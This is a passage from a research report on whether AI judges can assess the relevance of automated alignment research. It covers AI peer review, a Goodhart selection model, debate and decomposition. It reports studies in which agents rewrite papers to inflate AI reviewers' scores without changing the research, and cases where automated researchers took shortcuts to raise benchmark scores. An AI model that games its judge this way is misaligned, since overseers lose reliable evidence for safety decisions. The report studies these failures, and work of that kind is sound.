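Kim and colleagues come closer to testing importance, because the scientists in their study rated the significance of each criticism. The AI reviewers could read the paper's supplementary files and code and search the web. The table compares them with the human reviewers the scientists considered the best and worst on each paper. The significance score runs from 0 to 2 and covers only correct criticisms. The last column gives the share of criticisms that were correct, fully significant and well supported.

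| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more significant on average. This seems to contradict the complaints at AAAI about minor issues. One likely reason is that Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. Kim and colleagues consider this limit a stricter standard for the AI, but it may also have raised the average significance of its criticisms. A reviewer limited to five points will leave out typos, whereas a human reviewer who lists every small correction lowers their average. Letting the human reviewers choose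 their five most important points would have made the comparison fairer.

In this study, a criticism is significant if addressing it would meaningfully improve the paper. Recognising such criticisms is different from recognising a significant paper, because a reviewer could find the worst flaw in a study without noticing that the study's question is trivial. Kim and colleagues couldn't test whether reviewers notice trivial questions, because selective journals had already accepted all 82 papers in their sample.

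### What applies to alignment research

AI reviewers' ability to find errors should carry over best to alignment research, because alignment papers contain code, statistics and citations like those in other machine-learning papers. An AI review also costs little compared with a day of an expert's time. A lab would have to test the model and prompt it planned to use, since Zubeldia and colleagues found that results varied greatly with both. It would also need to check for false alarms, though they found false-alarm rates below 10% for most systems.

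AI reviewers' criticisms may also help people judge relevance. For example, the criticism that a model may have recognised the benchmark is also a reason to give the experiment's result less weight. Kim and colleagues' results suggest asking an AI reviewer for its few strongest objections instead of a complete list. An expert could then check each objection, which is easier than coming up with it.

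Using several AI reviewers would add less than their number suggests. In Kim and colleagues' study, two AI reviewers made the same criticism in about 21% of comparisons between their points, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the criticisms that human reviewers made. If one AI reviewer overlooks an assumption that alignment papers share, a second may well overlook it too. But no human reviewer made about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms, so a mixed panel would raise more distinct criticisms than either kind of reviewer alone.

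The AAAI system assesses significance in a way that doesn't suit alignment research. Its search ignores preprints and other unreviewed work, which make up much of the field. Even a complete search would only show how a result relates to the existing literature, but the result's relevance may depend on the abilities of a model that the literature doesn't cover yet.

Evidence that readers found AI reviews useful doesn't show that a safety team could rely on them when deciding whether to deploy a model. At AAAI, at least two people reviewed each paper in addition to the AI, and people made the final decision. A mistaken acceptance there only puts a weak paper in the proceedings.

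Two projects may provide better evidence, one about judgments of importance and the other about reviewers who work with AI. Scalene reports that UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, has opened grant-proposal data for tests of AI in peer review. Grant reviewers must judge whether a question is worth pursuing before anyone has results, much like a lab choosing among its agents' proposals. An experiment at NeurIPS 2026 randomly assigns each paper to be reviewed by people working alone, with a language model, or with a language model and structured guidance. Senior committee members then assess the reviews without knowing which kind they are reading. This will show whether AI help improves reviews, but not whether it improves decisions about which papers matter.

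Researchers could adapt the planted-flaw method to test relevance in alignment. They could take a paper that includes a control experiment showing that the model can't recognise its test, delete every mention of the control, and see whether an AI reviewer asks for one. Several experts would first need to agree that the missing control changes how much to rely on the result, since only three of the seven significance flaws in the AAAI sample convinced both inspectors.

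## Experiments on research written or selected to please the judge

Experiments with planted flaws show what an AI judge misses in papers that weren't written to please it. But once a lab uses the judge's scores to decide which results to keep, its agents' work will start to shift toward what the judge scores highly, even if none of the agents is scheming.

Suppose a lab's judge overrates large, clean improvements on well-known benchmarks. The lab reruns all the code, so every result that reaches the judge is correct. Each week the judge picks the ten results it rates highest out of 1,000, and the agents read those ten before starting the next batch. If most of the ten are methods that lower deception scores, this selection will lead to more of them in the next batch, including many tested on a benchmark that the next model will recognise as a test. If the lab also trains its agents on the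 judge's scores, or lets them revise a paper until its score stops rising, the agents will optimise the work itself to suit the judge. Either selection or optimisation can fill a research programme with results that pass every check but are almost useless to a safety team.

### Goodhart's law and the best of 100 results

This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A judge's scores may track relevance fairly well across ordinary papers but poorly among the papers with the highest scores.

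A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of a result's relevance and its appeal, which is everything else the judge likes about it. Relevance and appeal are normally distributed with a mean of 0, and their standard deviations are 1 and 2, respectively. Because they are independent, their variances add, so the score has a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24.

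The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × 2.24, or about 5.6. Relevance contributes one fifth of the variance and therefore, on average, one fifth of the winning score. The winner has an expected relevance of about 1.1 and an expected appeal of about 4.5. The table compares this with some variations.

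| Result chosen | Relevance | Appeal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 100 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Best of 10,000 | 1.7 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Best of 100, then 3 points of appeal added | 1.1 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Best of 100, spread of appeal halved | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Best of 100, spread of relevance halved | 0.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 |

Selection still helps, because the winner is more relevant than a random result. But most of the winner's score here comes from appeal, and a judge that scored only relevance would have picked a result with an expected relevance of 2.5.

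Optimising a result to please the judge can be worse than selecting from many results. An agent can reach a score of 8.6 by producing 10,000 results, which raises the expected relevance of the top-scoring one to 1.7. It can also reach 8.6 by producing 100 and adding 3 points of appeal to the top-scoring one, which takes much less work but leaves expected relevance at 1.1. The lab can't tell from the score which method the agent used.

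The model's numbers are invented, but the correlation they imply between score and relevance, 0.45, isn't extreme. Correlations between AI and human reviewers' scores give a rough comparison, although human scores don't measure relevance either. On ICLR papers, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) found a correlation of 0.15, and *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma et al., 2026) reports 0.57 for its own AI reviewer.

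The independence assumption could be wrong in either direction. If careful researchers choose better questions and also write more appealing papers, appeal is partly a sign of relevance, and selection works better than the table suggests. But if some feature adds 10 points to the scores of a few results, those results will win almost every time, regardless of their relevance.

### Changing the wording but not the research

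Several teams have tested whether authors can make a paper more appealing to the judge by rewriting it without changing the research. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text. Their main test used 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI systems. A language model wrote new abstracts in three styles, one of which exaggerated the paper's contribution. An AI reviewer rated the old and new versions eight times each, and the team counted a rewrite as successful when the average rating rose by a statistically significant amount.

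About 38% of attempts succeeded when counting the best of the three styles for each paper. Successful attempts raised the rating by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. If the other papers gained nothing, the average gains over all papers would be about 0.5 and 0.3 points. Testing three styles at a 5% significance threshold could produce up to 14% successes by chance, which would explain some of the 38% but not most.

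The scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the score for presentation. Contribution, the score closest to relevance, covers the importance of the research question, originality and potential impact. These were the same in both versions, so a good judge of relevance would have given both the same score. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that the new abstracts were no more fluent on a standard measure, so better prose doesn't seem to explain the gains.

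The effect was weaker on 20 published papers from Nature Communications, where the abstract is a smaller share of the text. The team tried one style of rewriting on these papers, and it succeeded on four with Gemini and one with GPT-5.4 Mini. Chance alone would produce about one success in 20.

Larger edits had larger effects. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) had an agent revise more than 500 unpublished preprints in response to AI reviews. The agent could change how a paper presented its work but not its data, figures, equations or proofs, and it kept a new version only if the reviews improved. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, this time including the failures. Repeated reviews of the same paper differed by much less than that, so picking lucky scores does not explain all of the gain.

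On a subset of papers, the team also tested an agent that was not trying to exploit the reviewer. It revised each paper over the same number of rounds, using a fixed list of common edits. Its papers gained 0.90 points with one reviewer and 0.55 with another, compared with 1.53 and 1.02 for the exploiting agent. Fairly ordinary revision against AI reviews therefore accounted for more than half of the inflation.

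In one of the team's examples, a reviewer had criticised a paper for using only two datasets. The revised paper described them as complementary, and the reviewer then listed this as a strength. The datasets and results had not changed, but the paper's score rose from 3 to 6.

The reviewers' criticisms were harder to influence than their praise. Their view of a paper's strengths improved in 86% of revision rounds, while their criticism of its weaknesses became milder in only 68% and harsher in the rest. Scores for papers with real gaps in their experiments also levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5. But in about one in six of the rounds where the score rose, the reviewer had become more critical of the paper's weaknesses, which the score alone would not show.

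The effects are much smaller when nobody selects versions by their scores. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models rewrite 120 ICLR submissions into 4,080 versions, most of which changed a single aspect of the presentation. They reported every version that passed their checks, whatever its score. More favourable presentation raised the overall score by 0.16 points on average, and less favourable presentation lowered it by 0.14. Combining all the favourable changes raised scores substantially when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, but hardly at all when GPT-5.5 did. Some of the content may have changed too, since the models could edit tables and the presentation of numbers.

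Describing a paper's novelty more cautiously lowered its score by 0.35 points on average, one of the larger effects. The penalty is small for a single paper, but over many rounds of selection or training, agents would learn to leave out the caution that a safety team needs to interpret a result.

Li, Hu and colleagues tested inflated language earlier, in *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025), but their evidence is much weaker. They exaggerated one paper's contribution by adding sentences, without any supporting data, to its abstract and conclusion. GPT-4o reviewed each version five times, and the average score rose from 85.8 for the original to 88.4 out of 100 for the inflated version. But two reviews of the inflated version gave it 85, the same as the original's lowest score. With one paper and so few reviews, the difference could easily be due to chance.

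Judges that read only abstracts may be especially easy to influence this way. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) points out that such a judge can detect a claim of originality but can't verify it.

### When the agent can also run new experiments

An agent that responds to reviews by running new experiments might improve the research itself, which rewriting the paper can't do. Vats and colleagues built AppliedScientist, a system that revises a paper's code, experiments and text over five rounds. They tested it on 25 rejected and five borderline ICLR papers. In the main test, the original human reviews guided the first revision, and an AI reviewer with no memory of earlier versions guided the rest.

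The AI reviewer's average score rose by 1.16 points, from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best version of each. Scores from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, whose feedback the agent never saw, rose by 0.65. Vats and colleagues take this as evidence that the papers really improved.

The second reviewer helps check whether the gains reflect more than the first reviewer's tastes. In the selection model, a second judge with unrelated tastes would on average give the winner only 1.1 points, about a fifth of the first judge's 5.6, because it would not respond to the features that appealed to the first judge. Here the second reviewer's gain was much larger, at 56% of the first one's. But the two AI reviewers may like the same things. Both gains also use the highest-scoring version of each paper, which inflates them if the scores are noisy. Nobody asked human reviewers to score the revised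 papers, which would have been a better check.

The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea, such as a lack of novelty or significance. Adding a missing comparison can make a study more sound, so the research probably did improve in that way. The system fixed few weaknesses in the idea partly because the rules required the agent to keep the paper's central contribution and leave unresolved any criticism that would have meant changing it.

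All 30 papers scored at least 6 in some version, up from 12 at the start. After the final round, the AI reviewer still objected to the novelty or significance of 13 of them. Reviewers in the rewording experiments sometimes dropped their objections, but this one kept them and raised its overall scores because the papers had improved in other ways. A lab that accepted every paper that reached a score of 6 would have accepted all 30, including those whose main idea the reviewer doubted.

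### A narrower set of ideas

Selection also achieves less when the agents propose results that differ less in relevance. If the standard deviation of relevance is 0.5 instead of 1, the one the judge picks from 100 has an expected relevance of only 0.3, as the table shows, even though the judge is no worse than before.

Some evidence suggests that agents propose a narrow range of ideas. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used five language models and five ways of organising agents to generate 219,655 research ideas in 12 scientific fields, each starting from five related papers. They measured how much the ideas in a research area differed in meaning, using the average distance between numerical representations of the texts. The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers from the same areas. They were also closer to the starting papers (an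 average distance of 0.32) than later human papers that cited at least one of those papers (0.41).

A language model labeled only 10.5% of the ideas as containing a research question absent from the five starting papers, but 90.4% as containing a new method. The lack of new questions matters for relevance because twenty new ways to lower the same deception score are useful only if that score is a meaningful measure of deception. But Tang and Yang give no matching figure for human researchers, who also spend much of their time applying new methods to old questions.

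The comparison of distances has problems too. A human paper may cite one of the starting papers for a minor technical detail and be about something else, whereas the agents had to develop an idea from all five. Model-written texts in the same format may also look more alike than their ideas are. Four of the five models were fairly small, although the ideas from the largest, GPT-5.4, were even less varied.

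The study also doesn't show that AI judges caused the narrowing. Two of the systems scored or ranked ideas, and their ideas were slightly more varied than those of a model that proposed an idea in one step. But the two systems could also search the literature, which the one-step model could not, so the extra variety may not have come from the ranking. A safer conclusion is that agents tend to propose similar ideas even before a judge selects among them.

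Revising for a judge may narrow research further, at least in how it is written. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers once in response to an AI review. The AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average, and the text of the papers became 6.5% more similar, but the experiments they described were as varied as before.

### Human reviewers and better judges

Human reviewers also respond to presentation. A famous author's name, for example, can change their recommendations, and they are right to give some credit for clear writing. The rewording effects above were all measured in AI reviewers, so they don't show that people would have been harder to influence.

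Baumann and colleagues offer some evidence that human scores are more informative than AI scores. On 8,015 ICLR papers with both human and AI reviews, the average human score ranked a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. But the committee read the human reviews before deciding, which gives human scores an advantage in predicting the decision.

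A stronger reason to treat the two differently is that an author can consult an AI judge thousands of times. The abstract experiment took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper. Li, Zhang and colleagues used about 17 times the usual computing budget on one paper that had gained half a point, and its score rose by roughly another point. Human reviewers don't give authors that many attempts, and different reviewers often want different things. An automated lab would probably give its agents unlimited access to the judge unless somebody decided to limit it.

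Another reply is that developers can improve the judge. In the selection model, halving the spread of appeal raises the winner's expected relevance to about 1.8, slightly more than producing 100 times as many results would. But it is hard to find a change that has this effect. Telling reviewers to be strict does not seem to be enough. In the experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, a strict prompt lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to presentation.

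A lab could also replace the judge with another model, which helps to the extent that the new judge has different weaknesses. When Li, Zhang and colleagues tested their reworded abstracts on other reviewers, fewer of them succeeded, but those that did gained about as much as before. Once agents can see the new judge's scores, they can adapt to it too.

### What has happened in alignment research so far

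The rewording experiments mostly used ordinary scientific papers, and the selection model depends on invented numbers. No study found so far has followed an alignment research programme long enough to see whether an AI judge filled it with irrelevant results, so this outcome is still a prediction.

A lab could look for early signs that research is being written or selected to please the judge. Experts could rate the relevance of a few results that the judge ranked highly and a few random ones, without knowing which were which. If the judge's scores kept rising over several months while the difference between the experts' ratings of the two groups shrank, the agents would be learning to get higher scores without doing research that matters more.

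Researchers have already seen parts of this process. Some of Anthropic's automated alignment researchers used shortcuts to raise their scores, and the agents in rTaste tended to rank experiments higher if they were likely to pass. But Anthropic's agents were exploiting a benchmark score, and nobody was rewarding the rTaste agents for pleasing a judge.

The persona project in the study by Kirgis and colleagues is a closer example, because an AI judge had some control over the work. In trial runs, agents had settled on an approach too early, so the team required 48 hours of exploration before an agent could start writing. Another AI agent could waive the rule if it rated the exploration sufficient. The research agents still settled too early.

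The human reviewers considered a few minor findings in the two rejected papers relevant. People whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed about the experiment had given this a median 60% chance. The study can't show whether selection would make irrelevant work more common, because no judge was choosing the best of many results.

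## Procedures meant to make AI judgments of relevance more reliable

Hiding a judge's scores from research agents makes the judge harder to game, but no better at recognising relevance. Bowkis and colleagues discuss procedures that might improve the judgment. A lab could train the judge on an easier task and hope the skill carries over, split the judgment into smaller questions, have models debate it, or condense the research so people have less to judge. Researchers have tried some of these on code, logic puzzles and replications of papers, but no study found so far has tested any of them on judging the relevance of alignment results.

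### Training on an easier task

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the "training proxy", which is the task a model trains on, from the "true task", which is the task developers want it to do. For relevance, the proxy might be predicting how models will score on existing deception tests, and the true task might be judging what those scores imply about the next model.

Training a model on a proxy task works only if doing well on the proxy means doing well on the true task, and if this still holds when the model moves from training to real use. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the second condition, since a developer can keep training the model on data from its real work. The first is harder to confirm because nobody can reliably grade the true task. One solution is to understand generalisation well enough to predict when a skill will carry over. The other is to find a better way to grade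 the true task, which would make the proxy no longer strictly necessary, though training on it might still take fewer resources.

The existing evidence of transfer comes from cases where researchers could score both the original task and the new one, but none of the scores measured relevance. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that research knowledge improved both a model's predictions of experimental results and its choice of experiments, within one research environment and across several. Mule and colleagues found that their models' skill at picking the better method carried over to a dataset built independently and in a different way. Judges trained on citations also did well on later papers.

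Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes for the true task. One is research that people completed after a model's training cutoff. Researchers could train copies of a model on different proxies, then see which copy best judges questions that later work has settled. Older and weaker models would be useful because people have completed more research since those models were trained.

For judgments of relevance, the later work could include the next model. Suppose a lab collected alignment results on one generation of models and then checked which of them held for the next generation. A judge trained before those checks could predict which results would hold, and the lab could grade its predictions. This would test relevance fairly directly, but it would not cover the first model capable enough to fool the checks.

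Evaluators also need to check dates carefully. *can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a LessWrong post, describes a test built from completed safety papers. A reader objected that its first figure listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised a paper from December 2025, although Anthropic had released the model that October. *IdeaTaste* avoids the problem of memorisation on its running leaderboard by scoring models' current proposals against papers published later. It also partly addresses the concern that a model might lose points for spotting a neglected opportunity. In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared.

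The other substitute is a task that experts can grade but novices can't. If a procedure helps novices reach the experts' answers, it might also help experts with questions beyond their own ability. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) could provide material for such tasks. It combines three benchmarks of the kind of argument used in philosophy and in forecasting AI's future, where experiments rarely settle questions, and its main dataset contains experts' ratings of arguments.

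This substitute assumes that the experts are right, so a procedure that taught novices the experts' shared mistakes would pass the test. The same problem applies to TASTE, which Baig and colleagues propose as a test for methods of training research judgment. TASTE is also too small to detect modest progress, because a method that raised accuracy by five percentage points would change about five of the 92 answers.

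### Splitting the judgment into parts

In the running example, a safety team starts out 80% confident that the next model is not deceptive, and then sees a low deception score. "How relevant is this score?" is a vague question. The team can make it more precise by asking how likely a deceptive model is to recognise the test. Call that probability r. A deceptive model gets a low score 10% of the time if it can't recognise the test and 90% of the time if it can, so overall it gets one with probability 0.1 + 0.8r. The team's confidence after a low score is then

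0.76 / (0.76 + 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.8r)).

An expert who thinks r is 20% ends up 94% confident, and one who thinks it is 80% ends up 84% confident. If the team needs 90% confidence to deploy, the two experts only have to agree on whether r is above or below about 40%. After splitting the question, they can see that they disagree about r and how precisely they need to estimate it.

The experts still have to estimate r. Suppose a colleague tests a current model and finds that it recognises one question in ten. The experts must then decide how much that finding implies about the next model, which is another question about relevance. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example, in which splitting still leaves the question of how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to whether the next agent is scheming. They point out that existing procedures assume one person can answer each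 part correctly, whereas experts may disagree about a part like this. Splitting can still help if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

Dividing a judgment into parts does help when the parts have clear standards. *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (2026) tested judges on attempts to replicate papers, which experts had graded on many separate points. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged all the points together, its agreement with the experts was about 0.60, and a larger computing budget didn't help. When the points were divided among separate calls to the model, agreement stayed between 0.73 and 0.79. On a set of legal tasks, the gain was smaller for stronger models, at 0.099 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.043 for Opus 4.8. These gains came from giving each decision more attention. But predicting whether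 the next model will recognise a test may require information the judge doesn't have, however much attention it gives the question.

In *Debate as Reward* (2026), several copies of one model judged whether two research proposals matched, and some of the copies first split the proposals into the components of their methods. Without that step, only 78% of the matches the judge accepted were real, because it accepted proposals that were only superficially similar. The version the researchers adopted made no false matches in their test but found only 30% of the true ones. A relevance judge that strict would discard most of the results a safety team needs.

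Putting the parts back together is also difficult. Bowkis and colleagues note that debate, for example, breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, so one bad step is enough to defeat it. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on each other, as when ten papers share an assumption, and no existing procedure combines such probabilities well.

### Having models debate

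A debate gives the judge objections that it might not have thought of. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether this helps a weak model judge the work of a stronger one. The stronger model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it. A critic, running on the same model, agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged solutions without hearing from a critic.

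The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models. The judge's score, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, rose by 7 to 16 points. Most of the gain came from approving fewer wrong solutions. The false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

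In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. It is also unclear whether the result carries over to tasks that no program can verify.

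Both conditions are hard to meet for relevance. A lab can't find out whether the critic is the better judge without a set of correct answers. Objections about relevance are also harder to check than objections to a program, where the critic can offer an input that makes the program fail and the judge can work through it. If a critic objects that the next model will recognise a benchmark, the judge can ask for the questions to be reworded and tried on a current model, but has to guess whether the result will apply to the next one.

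People may be better judges of a debate than weak models are. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference for debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. The discoveries take expertise to judge and were chosen so that neither the people nor the models would already know the answers. Such questions are closer to judging research than programming tasks are, so the finding is an argument for showing the debate to a person. The questions did have known answers, though, whereas no one knows how relevant a result will be to a future model.

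A lab should also compare debate with simpler methods that use the same computing time. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites several evaluations in which debate did not reliably beat one well-prompted model or repeated answers from the same model.

### Condensing a body of research

Bowkis and colleagues also propose a way to give people less to read. Every so often, an agent would write a few new research outputs that capture the findings of a large collection of papers. They call this a compactification. A second agent would read only the new outputs and try to predict the original papers' conclusions. The compactification would be scored on how accurate these predictions were, and the lab could train the writing agent on that score. Safety assessors would then have a handful of documents to check, with fewer dependencies between them to work out.

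Nobody has tested this, but the scoring rule could help expose shared assumptions that assessors might otherwise miss. If ten papers all depend on one theory of how AI assistants behave, stating that theory once may be the shortest way to let a reader predict all ten conclusions, so the rule would reward the agent for stating it.

It would also reward the agent for covering common conclusions before important ones. Suppose 999 of 1,000 papers report that some training method lowered a deception score, and one reports that new models recognise the benchmark. A compactification that omits the exception could still let a reader predict 99.9% of the conclusions. The lab could give the exception more weight, but somebody would first have to judge it more relevant.

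The second agent might also predict conclusions from its general knowledge, regardless of what the compactification contained. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) shows how to measure this. Its system wrote theories from papers available up to June 2025, and the researchers checked the theories' predictions against papers from the following six months. In one comparison, later papers supported 61% of the testable predictions when the system had read the literature, and 34% when it relied on memory alone. Theories written for accuracy instead of novelty did well either way, presumably because safe predictions require little reading. A test of a compactification needs the same comparison, with an agent that is given nothing to read.

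Relevance is also hard to judge because later questions may depend on different details. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied agents that shorten a text to answer one question and then need it for others. On a reading-comprehension dataset, a model kept only the sentences it considered necessary for the current question. Its accuracy on that question was 11.4 points higher than with a random selection of the same length. But Yao and colleagues found that such scores don't reliably show how well the shortened text will serve later questions. Shortened alignment papers would have to serve later questions too, because the next model may have abilities that make a discarded detail important.

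### Printing the judgment a model already has

Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested a much simpler repair, which worked. It applies when a model makes the right judgment, in this case about novelty, but obscures it in its answer. Zyskind took 40 research questions from papers that were newly accepted at COLM, a language model conference, and had appeared after the tested models were trained. For each question, each model searched the literature from before the submission deadline and answered an ordinary request about whether anyone had studied it. Then, in a fresh session, the model received the papers it had found and had to answer yes or no.

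GPT-6 Astra correctly answered no to 98% of the 40 questions, but only 8% of its ordinary answers plainly described the question as open. Most of the others acknowledged that it was open, then described earlier papers as having done most of the work. Always answering no would have scored 100% on these questions, but on a mixed set that included questions with published answers, the six systems were right 89% to 99% of the time, with both kinds of question weighted equally.

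The repair is a fixed template that prints the model's yes-or-no judgment first, then what the closest earlier paper leaves unanswered, according to the model's separate check of that paper, and then the related work. This raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. When all six systems had the same papers, the template raised the share from 52% to 92%. Just asking the models to state their judgment first raised it only to 63%, because the later paragraphs still made the question sound partly answered.

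Some of this success comes from the template itself, which states any judgment plainly, whether right or wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 wrongly classified 18% of the questions as already studied, so its share of plain answers rose only to 82%. It is also unclear whether the clearer answers lead to better decisions. Zyskind had other models read them and advise on whether to pursue the project, with mixed results, but did not test the answers on human readers.

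This result doesn't show that models can judge relevance, because a question that nobody has studied may also be one that nobody needs answered. The template can only recover a good judgment that the model already makes when asked directly. When models chose directly between proposals on TASTE, most did no better than guessing. A similar format might help an AI reviewer that lists serious faults among minor ones. The review could open with the objection that the reviewer, in a separate session, considered most damaging.

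Zyskind's study also suggests asking models for something more specific than a grade. When models estimated the probability that a question had been studied, they gave the studied question a higher estimate than the open one in 84% of pairs. When they graded novelty from 1 to 5, the grades ranked the two questions correctly only 52% of the time. For relevance, a lab might learn more by asking whether a score would hold up if the test were reworded than by asking for a grade from 1 to 5.

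### What a weak filter buys

An AI judge may still be useful as a filter even if none of these procedures improves it. Suppose agents produce 1,000 correct results, of which 50 are relevant, and the judge decides which ones people will read. The table assumes that the judge is equally accurate on relevant and irrelevant results.

| Accuracy on each kind | Results passed | Relevant results among them | Relevant results lost |
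|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 0 |
| 60% | 410 | 30 (7%) | 20 |
| 77% | about 257 | about 38 (15%) | about 12 |
| 95% | 95 | about 47 (50%) | about 3 |

At 60% accuracy, the filter passes 30 of the 50 relevant results and 380 of the 950 irrelevant ones. Relevant results are so rare that even at 95% accuracy, it would pass as many irrelevant results as relevant ones.

The figures of 60% and 77% are how often the best model and other researchers, respectively, picked the better of two proposals on TASTE. This pairwise accuracy isn't directly a filter's accuracy, because comparing two proposals doesn't require a judge to know where to draw the line between relevant and irrelevant. A rough conversion is possible if the judge's scores for relevant and irrelevant results follow two normal distributions with the same spread. A judge that picks the relevant result from a mixed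 pair 77% of the time then has an accuracy of about 70% with the best balanced cut-off, and passes about 320 results, 11% of them relevant. A pairwise accuracy of 60% converts to about 57%. Real filters could do worse, because judges often set the line too low and because the TASTE pairs exclude most close calls.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. A second, independent judge with 60% accuracy would cut the 410 results to 170, of which 18 (11%) would be relevant. A near copy of the first judge would mostly repeat its verdicts, and an exact copy would pass all 410 again.

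Different models also share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the worth of ten other judges at about 3.5 votes. Neither study used research papers, but copies of one model should have more highly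 correlated errors than models from different developers. If φ were 0.9, nine copies would be worth 1.1 votes.

A weak filter is good enough for deciding what people read first, as long as nobody deletes the rest. If an expert needs a day to read each result, reading in random order takes 20 days to find each relevant one. The 60% filter reduces that to about 14 days and the 77% filter to about 7. A weak filter is also good enough for choosing among experiments that cost a few dollars each, since a bad choice wastes little and the lab can run the rejected experiments later.

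Using a filter to decide which evidence reaches a safety assessment is different, because the filter can discard warnings. Suppose three of the 50 relevant results each show that a different test the team relies on is unreliable. If the filter's errors are independent, it loses at least one of these warnings 54% of the time at 77% accuracy and 78% of the time at 60% accuracy. Spot checks won't easily reveal the loss. The 77% filter rejects about 743 results, of which about 12 are relevant, so an expert who spends 50 days reading a random 50 of them has nearly an even chance of finding no relevant result.
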